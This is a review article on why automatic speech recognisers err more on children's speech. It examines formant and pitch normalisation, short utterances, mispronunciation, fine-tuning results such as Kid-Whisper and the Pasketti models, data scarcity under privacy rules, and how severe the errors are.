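The factor α is below 1 for a child. With α = 0.8, a seven-year-old's first three formants move from 700, 2,100 and 3,500 Hz to 560, 1,680 and 2,800 Hz, which is close to a young woman's. The program doesn't measure the child's vocal tract. It tries a series of factors, typically between 0.8 and 1.2, and keeps the one that makes the recording fit best with a statistical model of reference voices. The recogniser then computes its spectrogram on the rescaled frequencies. (Other versions calculate the factor from a measured property. *Fundamental Frequency Feature Normalization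 and Data Augmentation for Child Speech Recognition* (2021) uses the child's pitch.)

Rescaling the spectrum doesn't change the words, their timing or any mispronunciations, so a drop in errors has to come from the change in frequencies. But rescaling shifts the harmonics along with the formants, so it also changes the pitch, and a voice at 300 Hz looks like one at 240 Hz. *Transfer Learning for Robust Low-Resource Children's Speech ASR* (2022) argues that pitch and formants need separate scaling factors, because they don't differ between adults and children by the same ratio. Rescaling also can't correct the relative strength of the formants, which *ChildAugment* (2024) reports differs substantially between children and adults.

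With older recognisers, this kind of correction could remove most of the errors. In the 2010 study of mismatched voices, correcting the formants alone removed about two thirds of them. In *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias*, Patel and Scharenborg (2023) applied normalisation to a neural recogniser trained on about 430 hours of Dutch adults' speech. WER on children aged 6 to 13 reading aloud fell by about an eighth, from 42.9% to 37.5%. In the children's conversations with a machine, it fell from 50.2% to 44.4%. WER for adults reading the news fell from 9.6% to 9.3%, so normalisation closed only about 15% of the gap in read speech. The adults and children came from different corpora, so differences between the recordings may explain some of the remaining gap.

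Patel and Scharenborg also tested a Mandarin recogniser trained only on adults. Before any normalisation, it got 10.0% of characters wrong for children aged 7 to 11 who were reading aloud and 9.9% for adults, even though the children had shorter vocal tracts and higher voices. The training data included copies of the adult speech played 10% faster and slower, which shifts the formants and may have helped. On conversations with children aged 4 to 11, the same recogniser had an error rate of 38.8%, which normalisation lowered to 37.1%. A simple shift in frequency therefore explains very little of the difference between the two groups of children. The younger ages in the second group and the change from reading to conversation probably both contributed.

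### Do pitch and formants still matter?

Current recognisers are trained on so many voices that they may have learnt to handle a range of pitches and vocal tracts. In *Benchmarking Children's ASR with Supervised and Self-supervised Speech Foundation Models*, Fan, Shankar and Alwan (2024) tested whether adding more of this variation to the training data reduces errors. They adapted a small Whisper model to the speech of pupils in grades 3 to 5, with and without altered copies of the training recordings. WER was 9.3% without the copies, 8.8% with copies shifted in pitch and 9.0% with copies that simulated other vocal tract lengths. On a second set of recordings, both kinds of copy raised WER slightly, from 8.4% to 8.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model may already be robust to some of this variation. However, the model was also trained on real children's speech, so the result is weaker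 evidence about a Whisper model without such training.

In *Zero-Shot KWS for Children's Speech using Layer-Wise Features from SSL Models*, Kutum, Sinha and colleagues (2025) altered the children's test recordings. They used a keyword-spotting system, which finds particular words in speech, trained on British adults. The score is 1 for perfect detection and falls below zero when false alarms outweigh correct detections. With a conventional description of the sound, the system scored −4.83 on ten keywords. Speeding up the children's speech raised the score to −3.97, but making their formants more adult-like reduced it to −5.44, and lowering their pitch reduced it to −5.20. Replacing the conventional description with the internal vectors of wav2vec 2.0 raised the score to 0.54 on the unaltered recordings.

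Correcting pitch or formants hardly helped, while switching to a model trained on a large amount of speech helped enormously. The failed corrections are weak evidence against pitch and formants as causes, because altering a recording also leaves artefacts that can cause recognition errors. Kutum and colleagues had much more success adding childlike versions of the adult speech to the training data, which raised the score to between −0.97 and −0.31. That procedure also makes the training data more varied, so the gain may not come from the resemblance to children's speech.

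Converting adult voices to children's voices has had mixed results elsewhere. *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives* (2025) used recordings of 40 British children as the target voices. A recogniser trained on converted adult speech and then on five minutes of real child speech had a WER of 42.3% in Afrikaans and 74.7% in isiXhosa, compared with 42.6% and 73.9% when the adult speech was left unconverted. In other set-ups, adding converted copies to the original recordings lowered WER by about two points. The improvement would probably be larger if the voice were the main obstacle.

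Pitch still matters. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) found that shifting the pitch of recordings moderately degraded recognition, as did white noise and time stretching.

Recognisers also seem to lose useful information when they first convert a child's voice into a spectrogram. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend* (Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen, 2026) replaced only this step in a small Whisper model. The replacement splits the sound into 80 frequency bands, tracks how each band's loudness changes over time, and learns to even out loud and quiet passages. With identical training on children's speech, WER fell from 13.16% to 11.08%.

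This shows that sound still affects recognition after adaptation. But nearly half the gain came from replacing Whisper's fixed loudness adjustment with a learnt one, so the result doesn't show that children's pitch or formants cause the errors. The new version might also help adults just as much, since Ahadzi and colleagues didn't test any.

### Real and synthetic children

The most direct evidence that a child's pitch isn't enough to cause the errors is the synthetic test by Tay and colleagues, where Whisper had a WER of 3.7% on generated childlike speech and 21.7% on real children saying the same texts. The synthetic utterances had just as few words, so the test also rules out brevity as the sole cause. Whisper can apparently transcribe short sentences in a high voice accurately if the speaker is clear.

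That condition matters because a speech generator is trained to produce intelligible speech. The synthetic voices probably lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation of real children, as well as room echo, background noise and the change in sound when a child turns away from the microphone. The 18-point difference includes the effects of all of these. The formants may also differ from a real child's, since a generator asked for a child's voice might produce something closer to an adult imitating one.

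Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, came closer to real children's voices by cloning them. From a clip of about four seconds, their generator imitated a particular child reading new text. An unadapted small Whisper model had these results:

| Source of the voices | Real children | Cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 7 to 12 telling stories from pictures | 19.8% | 7.7% |
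| Pupils in grades 3 to 5 talking to a virtual tutor | 22.2% | 8.2% |

Cloning removed about 60% of the errors while keeping at least a resemblance to each child's voice. But Goodarzi and colleagues didn't match the texts, as Tay and colleagues did in their test. They removed "um" and "uh" before generating the speech and dropped duplicate texts, which would mostly exclude short answers such as "yes". Both steps make the synthetic sets easier to recognize.

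Measuring how much the voice contributes to the remaining 8% would require adult voices cloned by the same generator and reading the same texts, a comparison neither study included. If Whisper had a WER of 7% on those adult voices, a child's voice would account for about one point. Even without that comparison, a child's voice alone could contribute at most the full synthetic WER, which is well below the WER on real children.

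### Short utterances

Tay and colleagues also tested brevity separately from childhood. Their short English clips have fewer than six words and last 1.2 seconds on average. They come from a collection of YouTube speech, and nobody selected the speakers for being children. The benchmark has another set from the same collection, in which the researchers cut recordings off in the middle of a sentence or word. Those clips last 3.9 seconds on average and so offer a rough comparison:

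| Recogniser | Children | Short clips | Longer, cut-off clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.2% | 73.9% | 10.6% |
| Whisper Large V3 | 21.7% | 39.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.1% | 64.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26.7% | 40.7% | 13.0% |
| Nova 2 | 27.4% | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Scribe V1 | 29.3% | 57.2% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 29.4% | 38.7% | 38.1% |

Six of the seven recognisers had at least three times the WER on the short clips as on the longer ones, even though the longer ones break off abruptly. Brevity can clearly raise errors even when the speaker is not a child. But the short clips also include many sounds like "hmm", which have no settled spelling, so part of the difference may come from the clips' content rather than their length.

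The table also shows that difficulty with short clips and difficulty with children's speech are different weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro is the best of the seven on children's speech but the worst on short clips, while GPT-4o Transcribe is the reverse. The English-speaking children's clips average about four seconds, so brevity probably isn't the main cause of the errors. It should matter more for preschoolers, who often answer in a word or two.

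The synthetic test suggests that brevity might cause more errors when speech is unclear. Clear speech needs little context, and Whisper handled short synthetic sentences well. But when "cup" is pronounced "tup", the word is easy to work out in "I drank it from my tup" and hard to work out as a one-word answer. If brevity and pronunciation interact this way, their effects can't simply be added together, and neither accounts for a fixed share of the errors.

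### Pronunciation and disfluency

Children's mispronunciations must cause some errors, as when a child says "tea" for "key". It is much harder to tell how many, because a recogniser can make the same substitutions as a child. *The Role of Phonological Processes and Acoustic Confusability in Phone Errors* compared the sounds that recognisers confused in the speech of children aged five to nine with those they confused in the speech of reference speakers, who were adults in two of its three experiments. A recogniser may write "t" for "k" because the child said "t", a mispronunciation called velar fronting, but the two sounds are also acoustically similar, so it may confuse them even when the child says "k" correctly. Counting all such confusions as mispronunciations therefore overstates the effect of mispronunciation.

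Singh and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of pronunciation, which they found to be one to three points on three of their recognisers. They kept only recordings labelled "good", which contain only the target word, and an average over a whole recording is a coarse measure. In a better test, phoneticians would mark which words each child mispronounced, and researchers would then compare a recogniser's errors on correct and incorrect versions of the same word from the same child. This would hold the vocal tract, the microphone and the vocabulary constant.

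There is even less direct evidence that disfluency causes errors. The "good" label excludes recordings with extra speech, so the causal analysis could hardly have detected an effect of false starts or fillers. The synthetic tests remove hesitations, but they also remove unsteady articulation and background noise. A researcher could separate these by cutting hesitations out of real recordings, or adding them to synthetic ones, and checking how many of the other words the recogniser gets right. The count should exclude fillers, because a recogniser that omits "um" by design would otherwise seem to be failing.

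Of the four candidates, short utterances have the strongest evidence, since they lead to more errors in both children's speech and general speech. High formants and pitch caused many errors in older recognisers but seem to be a minor cause in current ones, at least for schoolchildren. Unclear or unsteady pronunciation probably causes many of the remaining errors, though nobody has yet separated its effect from those of disfluency and poor recordings.

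The finding on formants may not hold for the youngest children. The cloned voices belonged to children of about seven and over, whose formants are at most about 20% higher than a young woman's. Children under five have formants 41% higher than a young woman's on average, and rescaling them with α = 0.8, the limit in Patel and Scharenborg's search, would still leave them 13% too high. The vocal tract could therefore still be a serious obstacle to recognizing toddlers' speech, and experiments have barely tested this.

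## What training on children's speech repairs

Training a recogniser on children's speech roughly halves its error rate in the best recent experiments, and developers can do this without first knowing which feature of that speech causes the errors. Even after this training, the recogniser still makes far more errors on three- and four-year-olds' speech than on older children's, and it can make more errors than before on a different kind of recording.

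### Why transcribed children's speech is scarce

Whisper trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, while the largest public collection of children's speech in 2023, MyST, had 393 hours. According to The Learning Agency's *Finetuning ASR Models for Child Voices*, recording it took 13 years. Only about half of it was transcribed, and some of the transcripts were poor. Attia and colleagues found one that reads "No, I don't hearing even a candle burns", where the child had said "No, I don't hear anything when the candle burns". They suspect a weak recogniser produced it, in which case training on it would pass an old recogniser's mistakes on to a new one.

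Training data is scarcest for the youngest children. In *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, Li (2026) trained on 288 hours of recordings from DrivenData's competition. Of those hours, 180 came from children aged 8 to 11 and only 27 came from children aged 3 and 4. *ChildMandarin* (2024), a collection made to fill this gap in Mandarin, has 41 hours from 397 children aged 3 to 5.

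Privacy law limits what companies can do with the recordings of children's voices they receive. In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA) covers commercial online services that collect data from children under 13, and it treats a recording of a child's voice as personal information. The Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A service may act on a child's spoken request without a parent's consent only if it uses the audio for nothing else and deletes it immediately afterwards. A company that relies on this exception can't keep the audio to train a recogniser.

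A company can do this with a parent's consent, but it needs separate consent to pass the recordings to another company, unless the service couldn't work without sharing them. The Commission said that training AI does not qualify for this exception. No comparable federal rule covers adults' voices, which probably helps explain why companies have so much more adult speech.

Protecting children's identities also removes information researchers need. This is why MyST doesn't include its pupils' ages and genders. The CSLU Kids researchers recorded which languages each child spoke and any physical condition that affected their speech, but left both out of the released version.

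Some recordings can't be shared freely. To get one part of the competition's data, entrants had to request access through TalkBank's *Child Speech Challenge* page and wait for approval, which usually took a few days. DrivenData trained its own final models on other audio that was too sensitive to share even with entrants. It released those models so other developers can benefit from the recordings without hearing them.

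Transcribing is slow too. DrivenData's annotation work ran from May 2025 to July 2026 and produced 253 hours of newly annotated speech, including 164 hours with phonetic labels. Altering adult recordings to sound childlike takes less work, but too much altered speech in the training mix makes recognition worse, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Doctoral defence of Vishwanath Pratap Singh B. Tech, 21.5.2026*.

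### From Kid-Whisper to the Pasketti models

In 2023, Attia and colleagues fine-tuned a small English-only Whisper model on the usable part of MyST and called the result Kid-Whisper. Word error rate fell from 13.9% to 9.1% on MyST pupils who were not in the training data, but rose from about 3% to 4.2% on audiobook readings by adults.

The On Top of Pasketti competition, which ran from January to April 2026, provided more varied recordings, including reading aloud, storytelling, conversations with robots, classroom talk and speech from clinics. The three best entries for transcribing words had WERs of 19.4%, 19.5% and 19.8%, less than half those of Whisper and KidWhisper. All three fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Flasterstein and colleagues estimate that the best entries cost $50 to $250 in cloud computing to train, so cost is hardly an obstacle.

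The training data was unreliable, so Watanabe, the winner, ran a fine-tuned recogniser over the recordings and discarded those where its output differed too much from the transcript. No cut-off cleanly separated bad data from difficult speech, so he made several datasets with different cut-offs, fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR on each, and averaged the parameters of the resulting models. The averaged model had a WER of 18.9% on the public test set and 48.4% on noisy classroom recordings.

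The competition produced no clear remedy for classroom noise. Flasterstein and colleagues say that the winners of a separate prize for noisy recordings mixed classroom sounds into their training data. But one of the four winners altered no recordings, and another mainly added synthetic speech made from lists of single words.

DrivenData then retrained the winning approach on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children and released the result as pasketti-word. These are its error rates on held-out recordings, next to those of pasketti-phonetic, which transcribes the sounds a child makes:

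| Age | pasketti-word, words wrong | pasketti-phonetic, sounds wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31% | 36% |
| 5–7 | 11% | 32% |
| 8–11 | 10% | 21% |
| 12 and over | 5% | 16% |

The oldest group's recordings are unusual in containing isolated sounds and words, so the two youngest groups are more informative. From the youngest group to the next, word errors fall by almost two thirds, while errors in individual sounds hardly fall at all. Five-year-olds' sounds may still be hard to identify, even though their words are predictable enough for a recogniser with a language model to work out. Sound errors may also have stayed high because pasketti-phonetic was trained on only 116 hours of phonetically transcribed speech.

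### Starting from scratch or from a bigger model

Fine-tuning usually starts from a model trained mostly on adult speech, which might leave a bias towards adult voices. In *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR*, Ying, Shankar and colleagues tested this by also training recognisers from scratch on children's speech alone. The recordings came from MyST, CSLU Kids and CMU Kids, which contains sentences read by 76 children.

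With little data, training from scratch mostly failed. The spontaneous part of CSLU Kids has 31 hours of speech, and recognisers trained only on its spectrograms had word error rates (WERs) of 59% to 96%. A small Whisper model fine-tuned on the same part had a WER of 11.6%. When the researchers pooled all the collections, the WERs of the recognisers trained from scratch fell to between 22% and 29%.

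The results by age are more surprising. OWSM, in the table below, is an open model with a billion parameters, trained on 180,000 hours of public speech:

| Recogniser | Ages 4–7 | Ages 8–10 | Ages 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium, no added training | 39.1% | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| OWSM, fine-tuned on children | 9.0% | 7.3% | 1.8% |
| Trained from scratch on children | 10.5% | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| The same, with the youngest and oldest groups repeated | 7.8% | 10.0% | 2.3% |
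| Trained from scratch, with WavLM's features as input | 32.0% | 11.3% | 6.3% |

A recogniser trained only on children's speech had the lowest error rate for the youngest children. In training it, the researchers used each recording of a child aged 4 to 7 four times and each recording of a child aged 11 to 15 twice. This added no new speech, but errors on the youngest group fell by a quarter and errors on the other groups fell slightly. Some of the errors on young children therefore came from how little weight their speech had in training.

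Much of that success probably depends on the shared prompts. The children in CSLU Kids read from the same list of 319, so a recogniser trained on some of the children has already been trained on most of the words the others say. The same recogniser still had a WER of 22.0% on the spontaneous part of the collection. The experiment shows that a recogniser can learn to transcribe young children's voices when their words are roughly predictable, which is much easier than transcribing a four-year-old's conversation.

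The last row suggests a real bias towards adults. WavLM is a model that learnt to represent sound from 94,000 hours of mostly adult English. Replacing ordinary spectrograms with its output tripled the WER at ages 4 to 7 but barely changed it at ages 8 to 10. However, these features learnt from mostly adult speech often helped when there was only one small collection to train on, cutting WER on the spontaneous recordings from 96.1% to 44.9%.

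Ying and colleagues tested Whisper models with up to 1.55 billion parameters and OWLS models with up to 9 billion. Errors on children's speech fell as the models grew to about a billion parameters, then levelled off or rose. None of these models was fine-tuned on children's speech, and the OWLS models were all trained on the same 180,000 hours of speech. The result gives reason to doubt that a larger model can make up for a lack of children's speech in training, but it doesn't show at what size fine-tuned models would stop improving.

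Model size mattered after fine-tuning in the Kid-Whisper experiments. The small and medium English models both started with a WER of about 32% on spontaneous speech from CSLU Kids. The best fine-tuned small model reached 27.2% and the best medium model 16.5%, though neither was trained on any of that speech. Both models have fewer than a billion parameters, so this fits the other result.

### Should a recogniser use the child's age?

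A single model for all children has to handle both a three-year-old and a twelve-year-old. Li tried giving each age group its own small set of parameters. The base recogniser was Parakeet, whose 600 million parameters Li left unchanged. After each of the encoder's 24 layers, Li inserted a small trainable network called an adapter. Leaving out a rescaling step, it computes:

new h = h + U φ(D h)

Here h is the layer's output, a list of 1,024 numbers. The matrix D compresses h to 128 numbers, φ is a simple nonlinear function, and the matrix U expands the result back to 1,024. Training changes only D and U, which have 6.3 million parameters across all layers.

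Li first trained one adapter on all the children together:

| Age | Training speech | Without adapter | With shared adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 27 hours, 200 children | 58.2% | about 37% |
| 5–7 | 72 hours, 1,629 children | 34.2% | 14.9% |
| 8–11 | 180 hours, 1,012 children | 14.7% | about 8.5% |
| 12 and over | 6 hours, 148 children | 41.1% | 4.8% |
| All, including unknown ages | 288 hours, 2,993 children | 23.8% | 12.5% |

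The shared adapter removed about a third of the errors at ages 3 to 4 and more than half at ages 5 to 7. The oldest group improved most despite having only six hours of speech, because its recordings are all single-word pronunciation samples and the adapter could learn that format.

Adding a second, smaller adapter for each age group lowered overall WER from 12.5% to 12.3%, a small gain compared with the 11 points from the shared adapter. The improvement is statistically significant and seems related to age, since a second adapter without age information raised WER to 13.1%. The system doesn't need the child's actual age. A small classifier predicted the age group correctly 74% of the time, mostly confusing neighbouring groups, and blending its two most likely choices also gave a WER of 12.3%. Longer training and a larger shared adapter hardly helped, so a lack of adjustable parameters doesn't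 seem to be limiting the recogniser's accuracy.

Li's figures also help explain why ZFTurbo's entry had twice the WER on the hidden test as on its own validation recordings. Li kept each child's recordings in one part of the data and still got a WER of 12.5%, while Watanabe's adapted Parakeet got 23.5% on the organisers' public test. The organisers' tests were probably harder, whether or not ZFTurbo's training and validation data shared any speakers.

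### Learning from examples and hiding the speaker

Some recognisers can adapt without any retraining. Zheng, Yegorova and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025), in *TICL+*, gave a general speech-and-text model, Microsoft's Phi-4, a few transcribed recordings of children together with the one to transcribe. Their system first drafts a rough transcript and finds the 300 stored recordings with the most similar text. From these it picks the few that sound most like the new recording. The table shows the best WER with one to four examples:

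| Recordings | No examples | Chosen by text | Chosen by text and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyST, talking to a tutor | 12.8% | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| CSLU Kids, reading prompts | 16.2% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| ENNI, telling stories | 14.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| RSR, repeating sentences | 20.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% |

The largest gains came on CSLU Kids and RSR, where many children say the same sentences, so the system may often have found another child saying exactly the words it had to transcribe. Shared text can't fully explain the gains, because on RSR choosing examples by text alone achieved little, while choosing them by both text and sound cut errors by 39%. The gains of about 20% on MyST and ENNI are a better guide to how much the method would help a child speaking freely. On MyST, a single example chosen by text alone raised the WER to 17.3%.

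Shrivastava, Speights and Pathak, in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, tried to make Whisper ignore who is speaking. While they fine-tuned it on children's speech, a second network tried to guess traits such as the speaker's age, gender or speech disorder from the encoder's output. Training then adjusted the encoder to make transcription better and the guesses worse. In general form, it minimises:

transcription error − λ × error in guessing the speaker's traits

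The number λ sets how strongly the training favours hiding the traits. To hide them, the training uses a technique called gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the second network's corrections before they reach the encoder. Shrivastava and colleagues say the resulting model makes fewer errors but give no error rates.

This method removes information about the speaker's age, while Li's uses it. Without that information, a recogniser can't treat "tea" as a possible "key" only when the speaker is a small child, so knowing that a speaker is three should help with that word. But removing the speaker's traits might keep a recogniser from making errors on clear speech just because the voice is high. Li's small gain suggests that age information has some value, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same recordings.

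### Do the gains carry over to other recordings?

Fine-tuning and testing on the same collection can make the gain look larger than it is. The Learning Agency points out that a model also learns the collection's transcription rules, background noise and topics. Its table of results from Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned a large Whisper model on a mixture of children's collections, shows word error rate falling from 74% to 3% on the unusually difficult British recordings, so much of that gain probably came from learning features specific to those recordings.

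Across seven collections of children's speech, the same model cut the average WER from 39.6% to 11.1%. That is lower than Whisper's average of 12.8% on 14 sets of adult recordings, and The Learning Agency concludes that the gap between children and adults disappears. However, the comparison favours the children because the model was trained on other recordings from their collections, while the adult figure comes from Whisper without such training.

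Singh and colleagues ran a stricter test. They fine-tuned Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on MyST and tested both on the scripted part of CSLU Kids. The preprint gives the results twice, once overall and once by grade, and the two sets of figures conflict:

| Recogniser | Overall | Kindergarten | Grade 1 | Grade 5 | Grade 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, original | 26.3% | 84.6% | 37.5% | 18.7% | 22.4% |
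| Whisper, fine-tuned | 25.2% | 62.8% | 45.9% | 33.4% | 47.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0, original | 54.0% | 66.8% | 42.4% | 22.3% | 55.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 32.4% | 88.1% | 62.2% | 50.5% | 92.8% |

After fine-tuning, both models improve overall. By grade, Whisper improves only in kindergarten and gets worse in every grade from 1 to 10, while wav2vec 2.0 gets worse at every grade level. The two sets of figures can't both be right, because fine-tuned Whisper's overall WER is below its lowest WER in any grade (31.7%), which is impossible for an average. The preprint's text nevertheless describes the fine-tuned models as better across the ages.

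The grade figures are more believable than the overall figure for the fine-tuned Whisper, because in every grade the substitutions, deletions and insertions add up to the WER, apart from rounding. Overall, they add up to 28.8% instead of 25.2%. Attia and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they made the same transfer with the same small multilingual Whisper. After training on MyST, its WER on the scripted part of CSLU Kids rose from 25.2% to 55.5%. The small English-only model's WER rose from 21.3% to 33.9%.

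But on the spontaneous part of CSLU Kids, the same training on MyST improved both models, to about 28.5%. The two parts were recorded for the same project with largely the same children, so the children's voices can't explain why results improved on one part and worsened on the other. The kind of speech probably explains it. MyST consists of conversations about science, and Attia and colleagues had removed its one- and two-word recordings and joined most of the others into clips of nearly 30 seconds. The training therefore improved recognition of conversation but worsened recognition of isolated words and short prompts.

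Adding 35 hours of scripted speech from CSLU Kids to the training data cut the English-only model's WER on the scripts to 2.6%. That figure overstates the model's accuracy because Attia and colleagues shuffled the recordings before dividing them, so the same children and prompts almost certainly appear in both the training and test data.

Singh and colleagues also concluded that fine-tuning makes a recogniser less sensitive to a child's age but leaves it weak on short utterances. In their follow-up study, they derived the causal graph from the data and estimated that fine-tuning reduced the effect of age on Whisper's errors from 4.0 to 2.3 points. The effect of utterance length stayed at about 3.9 points.

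A speech recognizer can become less sensitive to age by getting worse on older children. If the grade figures are right, fine-tuning narrowed Whisper's gap between kindergarten and grade 5 from 66 points to 29. About 22 points of that 37-point reduction came from better recognition in kindergarten and 15 from worse recognition in grade 5.

### Which kinds of shift more data repairs

More recordings help most with covariate shift, where the words are the same but the sounds differ. The recogniser that Ying and colleagues trained from scratch had a fifth of Whisper's WER on children aged 4 to 7 reading mostly familiar prompts. But the recordings have to match the conditions as well as the voices. Watanabe's model was trained on hundreds of hours of children's speech and still got nearly half the words wrong in noisy classrooms.

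Fixing label shift, a change in what speakers say, requires training text that resembles what they will say. Training on children's conversations about science improved recognition of other conversations but worsened recognition of isolated words, even though children spoke both. A developer could fix some of this without recording anyone, by generating speech from lists of words that children are likely to say. But this could replace one mismatch with another, since a recogniser trained on a narrow set of prompts will be biased towards those prompts everywhere.

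More data can make matters worse when there is concept shift, meaning that the transcript counted as correct for the same speech changes. MyST's transcripts keep hesitations and repetitions, while those of CMU Kids and the scripted part of CSLU Kids give only the intended words. A recogniser trained on all three learns to write "the the dog" for one child and "the dog" for another, even when both say the same thing. Ying and colleagues identify this as an obstacle to combining collections.

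After training on MyST, Kid-Whisper began to keep the filler "like", which the original Whisper had left out. Under the competition's rule for words, keeping it would count as an error. Developers could label each training recording with the rule its transcript follows, rather than rewrite all the transcripts under one rule. Users could then choose which rule the model applies.

### Too little data or harder speech?

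Even pasketti-word gets 31% of words wrong at ages 3 to 4, nearly three times its rate for children only slightly older. Flasterstein and colleagues think the most direct way to improve is probably to collect or annotate more speech where models struggle most, including from younger children. Li's training data supports this, since it had just 27 hours from three- and four-year-olds. The gain from repeating young children's recordings also supports it, because it shows that recognisers had not yet learnt all they could even from the speech available.

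But the difference in training data seems too small to explain the difference in errors. Li had 72 hours from children aged 5 to 7, only 2.7 times as much as from the youngest group. Under Radford and colleagues' rule for whole languages, WER halves with every sixteenfold increase in training data. If that rule applied here, 2.7 times as much speech would cut the youngest group's WER from 37% to about 29%, still about twice the 14.9% for children aged 5 to 7. Reaching 14.9% would take around 40 times as much speech, or over a thousand hours from three- and four-year-olds.

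This is a rough estimate, since the rule describes whole languages and Li tested only 13 children aged 3 to 4. It also ignores how much training on older children's recordings helps with recognizing the youngest group. Even so, it suggests that something other than the number of training hours makes these recordings harder to recognize.

Some of that difficulty may come from the speech itself. Young children pronounce words less consistently, so each recording is a poorer guide to how the child will say the word next time. More training data can't show whether a child who says only "tea" means "key", but it could teach a recogniser that "key" is a likely alternative at that age, which would help whenever there is some context.

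Comparing two people's transcripts of the same recordings could help separate the two explanations. If the transcribers disagreed on 25% of the words spoken by children aged 3 to 4, a recogniser with a WER of 31% would already be near the limit of what the recordings allow. Developers could also train the same model on 7, 14 and 27 hours of preschoolers' speech and check whether errors were still falling at 27 hours. A steep fall would justify the expense of collecting more speech. If errors had levelled off, that would suggest the remaining ones came from the speech itself, the microphones or the transcripts.

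## Whether errors on children are worse as well as more frequent

Pasketti-word's error rate of 31% at ages 3 to 4 measures how often errors occur, not how much harm they do. Many studies have found that recognisers make more errors on children's speech than on adults', but there is much less evidence that each error also does more harm.

The two claims concern different parts of one product:

expected harm = chance of an error × chance that an error is harmful × average cost of a harmful error

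Error severity is the product of the last two factors. In the invented example below, a recogniser gets 5% of adults' words wrong and 15% of children's, and every harmful error does the same amount of harm.

| Speakers | Errors per 1,000 words | Harmful share of errors | Harmful errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Children, same severity | 150 | 2% | 3 |
| Children, harmful share doubled | 150 | 4% | 6 |
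| Children, harmful share halved | 150 | 1% | 1.5 |

If the same share of errors is harmful for children as for adults, three times as many errors do three times the harm. If that share also doubles, they do six times the harm, and a developer who looked only at WER would underestimate the harm by half. The share could also be lower for children, because some errors on young children's speech are such obvious nonsense that a reader would ignore them. Transcribing "firetruck" as "why do not you wear" may be one of these.

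A recogniser that makes more errors of every kind on children's speech will also make more harmful ones, so a count of harmful errors per recording can't show whether its errors on children are worse or only more frequent. The test of severity is whether harmful errors make up a larger share of all errors for children than for adults. How much harm an error does also depends on whether the recogniser's output is used by a toy, a teacher or a speech therapist.

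### Inserted words in kindergarten

For Whisper, at least, the errors on the youngest children differ in kind as well as number. In the results by grade from Singh and colleagues, Whisper's substitutions rise from 10.4% in grade 4 to 34.8% in kindergarten, which is a little over three times as many. Its insertions rise from 2.4% to 47.4%, or about twenty times as many. Dividing insertions by total errors gives these shares:

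| Recogniser | Insertions as a share of errors, grade 4 | Insertions as a share of errors, kindergarten |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 14% | 56% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 24% | 19% |
| HuBERT | 27% | 28% |
| MMS | 43% | 43% |

The other three recognisers also insert more words for kindergarten children, but roughly in proportion to their other errors. Whisper is the only one of the four with a text decoder. A decoder that outputs likely text when the sound is unclear would produce this pattern, so there is reason to suspect that Whisper invents words for the youngest children.

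Another result is evidence against the possibility that Whisper's insertions were real speech, either from a teacher in the background or from the child but missing from the reference transcript. In either case, all four recognisers would tend to insert the same words. But Singh and colleagues calculated that always choosing the best of the four outputs for each recording would reduce kindergarten insertions to 10.1%. Most of Whisper's insertions were therefore on recordings for which another recogniser had a better transcript with fewer extra words.

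But these are only counts, and nobody has published the inserted words. Some will come from Whisper splitting a long word in two. Others may come from loops, in which the decoder writes the same word over and over. In a set of 100 five-word recordings, a single loop that adds 200 extra words would produce an insertion rate of 40% (200 in 500 words), even if Whisper inserted nothing in the other 99.

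Loops can distort WER this much. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested a version of Whisper tuned on Malaysian speech and found a WER of 60.7% on one set of recordings. Excluding the roughly 1% of clips where the output repeated a token at least six times in a row lowered the WER to 33.9%. A loop is a serious failure, but readers can spot it at once, so it is much less likely to mislead them than an invented sentence.

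The sudden change between kindergarten and grade 1 in Singh's figures also fits this possibility. Insertions make up 27% of Whisper's errors in grade 1, when the children are only a year older, and a handful of runaway transcripts could produce this difference. Reporting the share of recordings with any inserted words, as well as the total number of inserted words, would show whether the problem affects most kindergarten children or only a few recordings.

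Fine-tuning Whisper on older children's conversations reduced its insertion rate on kindergarten speech from 47.4% to 20.6%, although its substitution rate rose slightly, from 34.8% to 38.9%. On grade 4 speech, the same training increased the insertion rate from 2.4% to 7.7%.

### Taboo words in children's videos

Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) found harmful words in transcripts of material made for children. For their paper, *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, they collected 7,013 English-language videos from 24 popular YouTube Kids channels, including Sesame Street and Ryan's World. They took YouTube's own transcript of each video, made another with Amazon Transcribe, a commercial recogniser, and searched both for words unsuitable for children.

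To build the list, they merged a public collection of more than 1,300 offensive words with 76 taboo words from a field study of children aged one to ten. The merged list included "fairy", "pig" and "chicken", so they removed every word that occurred at least five times in the subtitles of 57 films rated suitable for all ages. They also removed nationalities and religions by hand, which left 1,301 words.

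Even that list flagged innocent uses, such as Santa Claus saying "ho ho ho". Ramesh and colleagues therefore picked out 16 words that are unambiguously inappropriate. Nearly one in ten videos had at least one of these words in either transcript.

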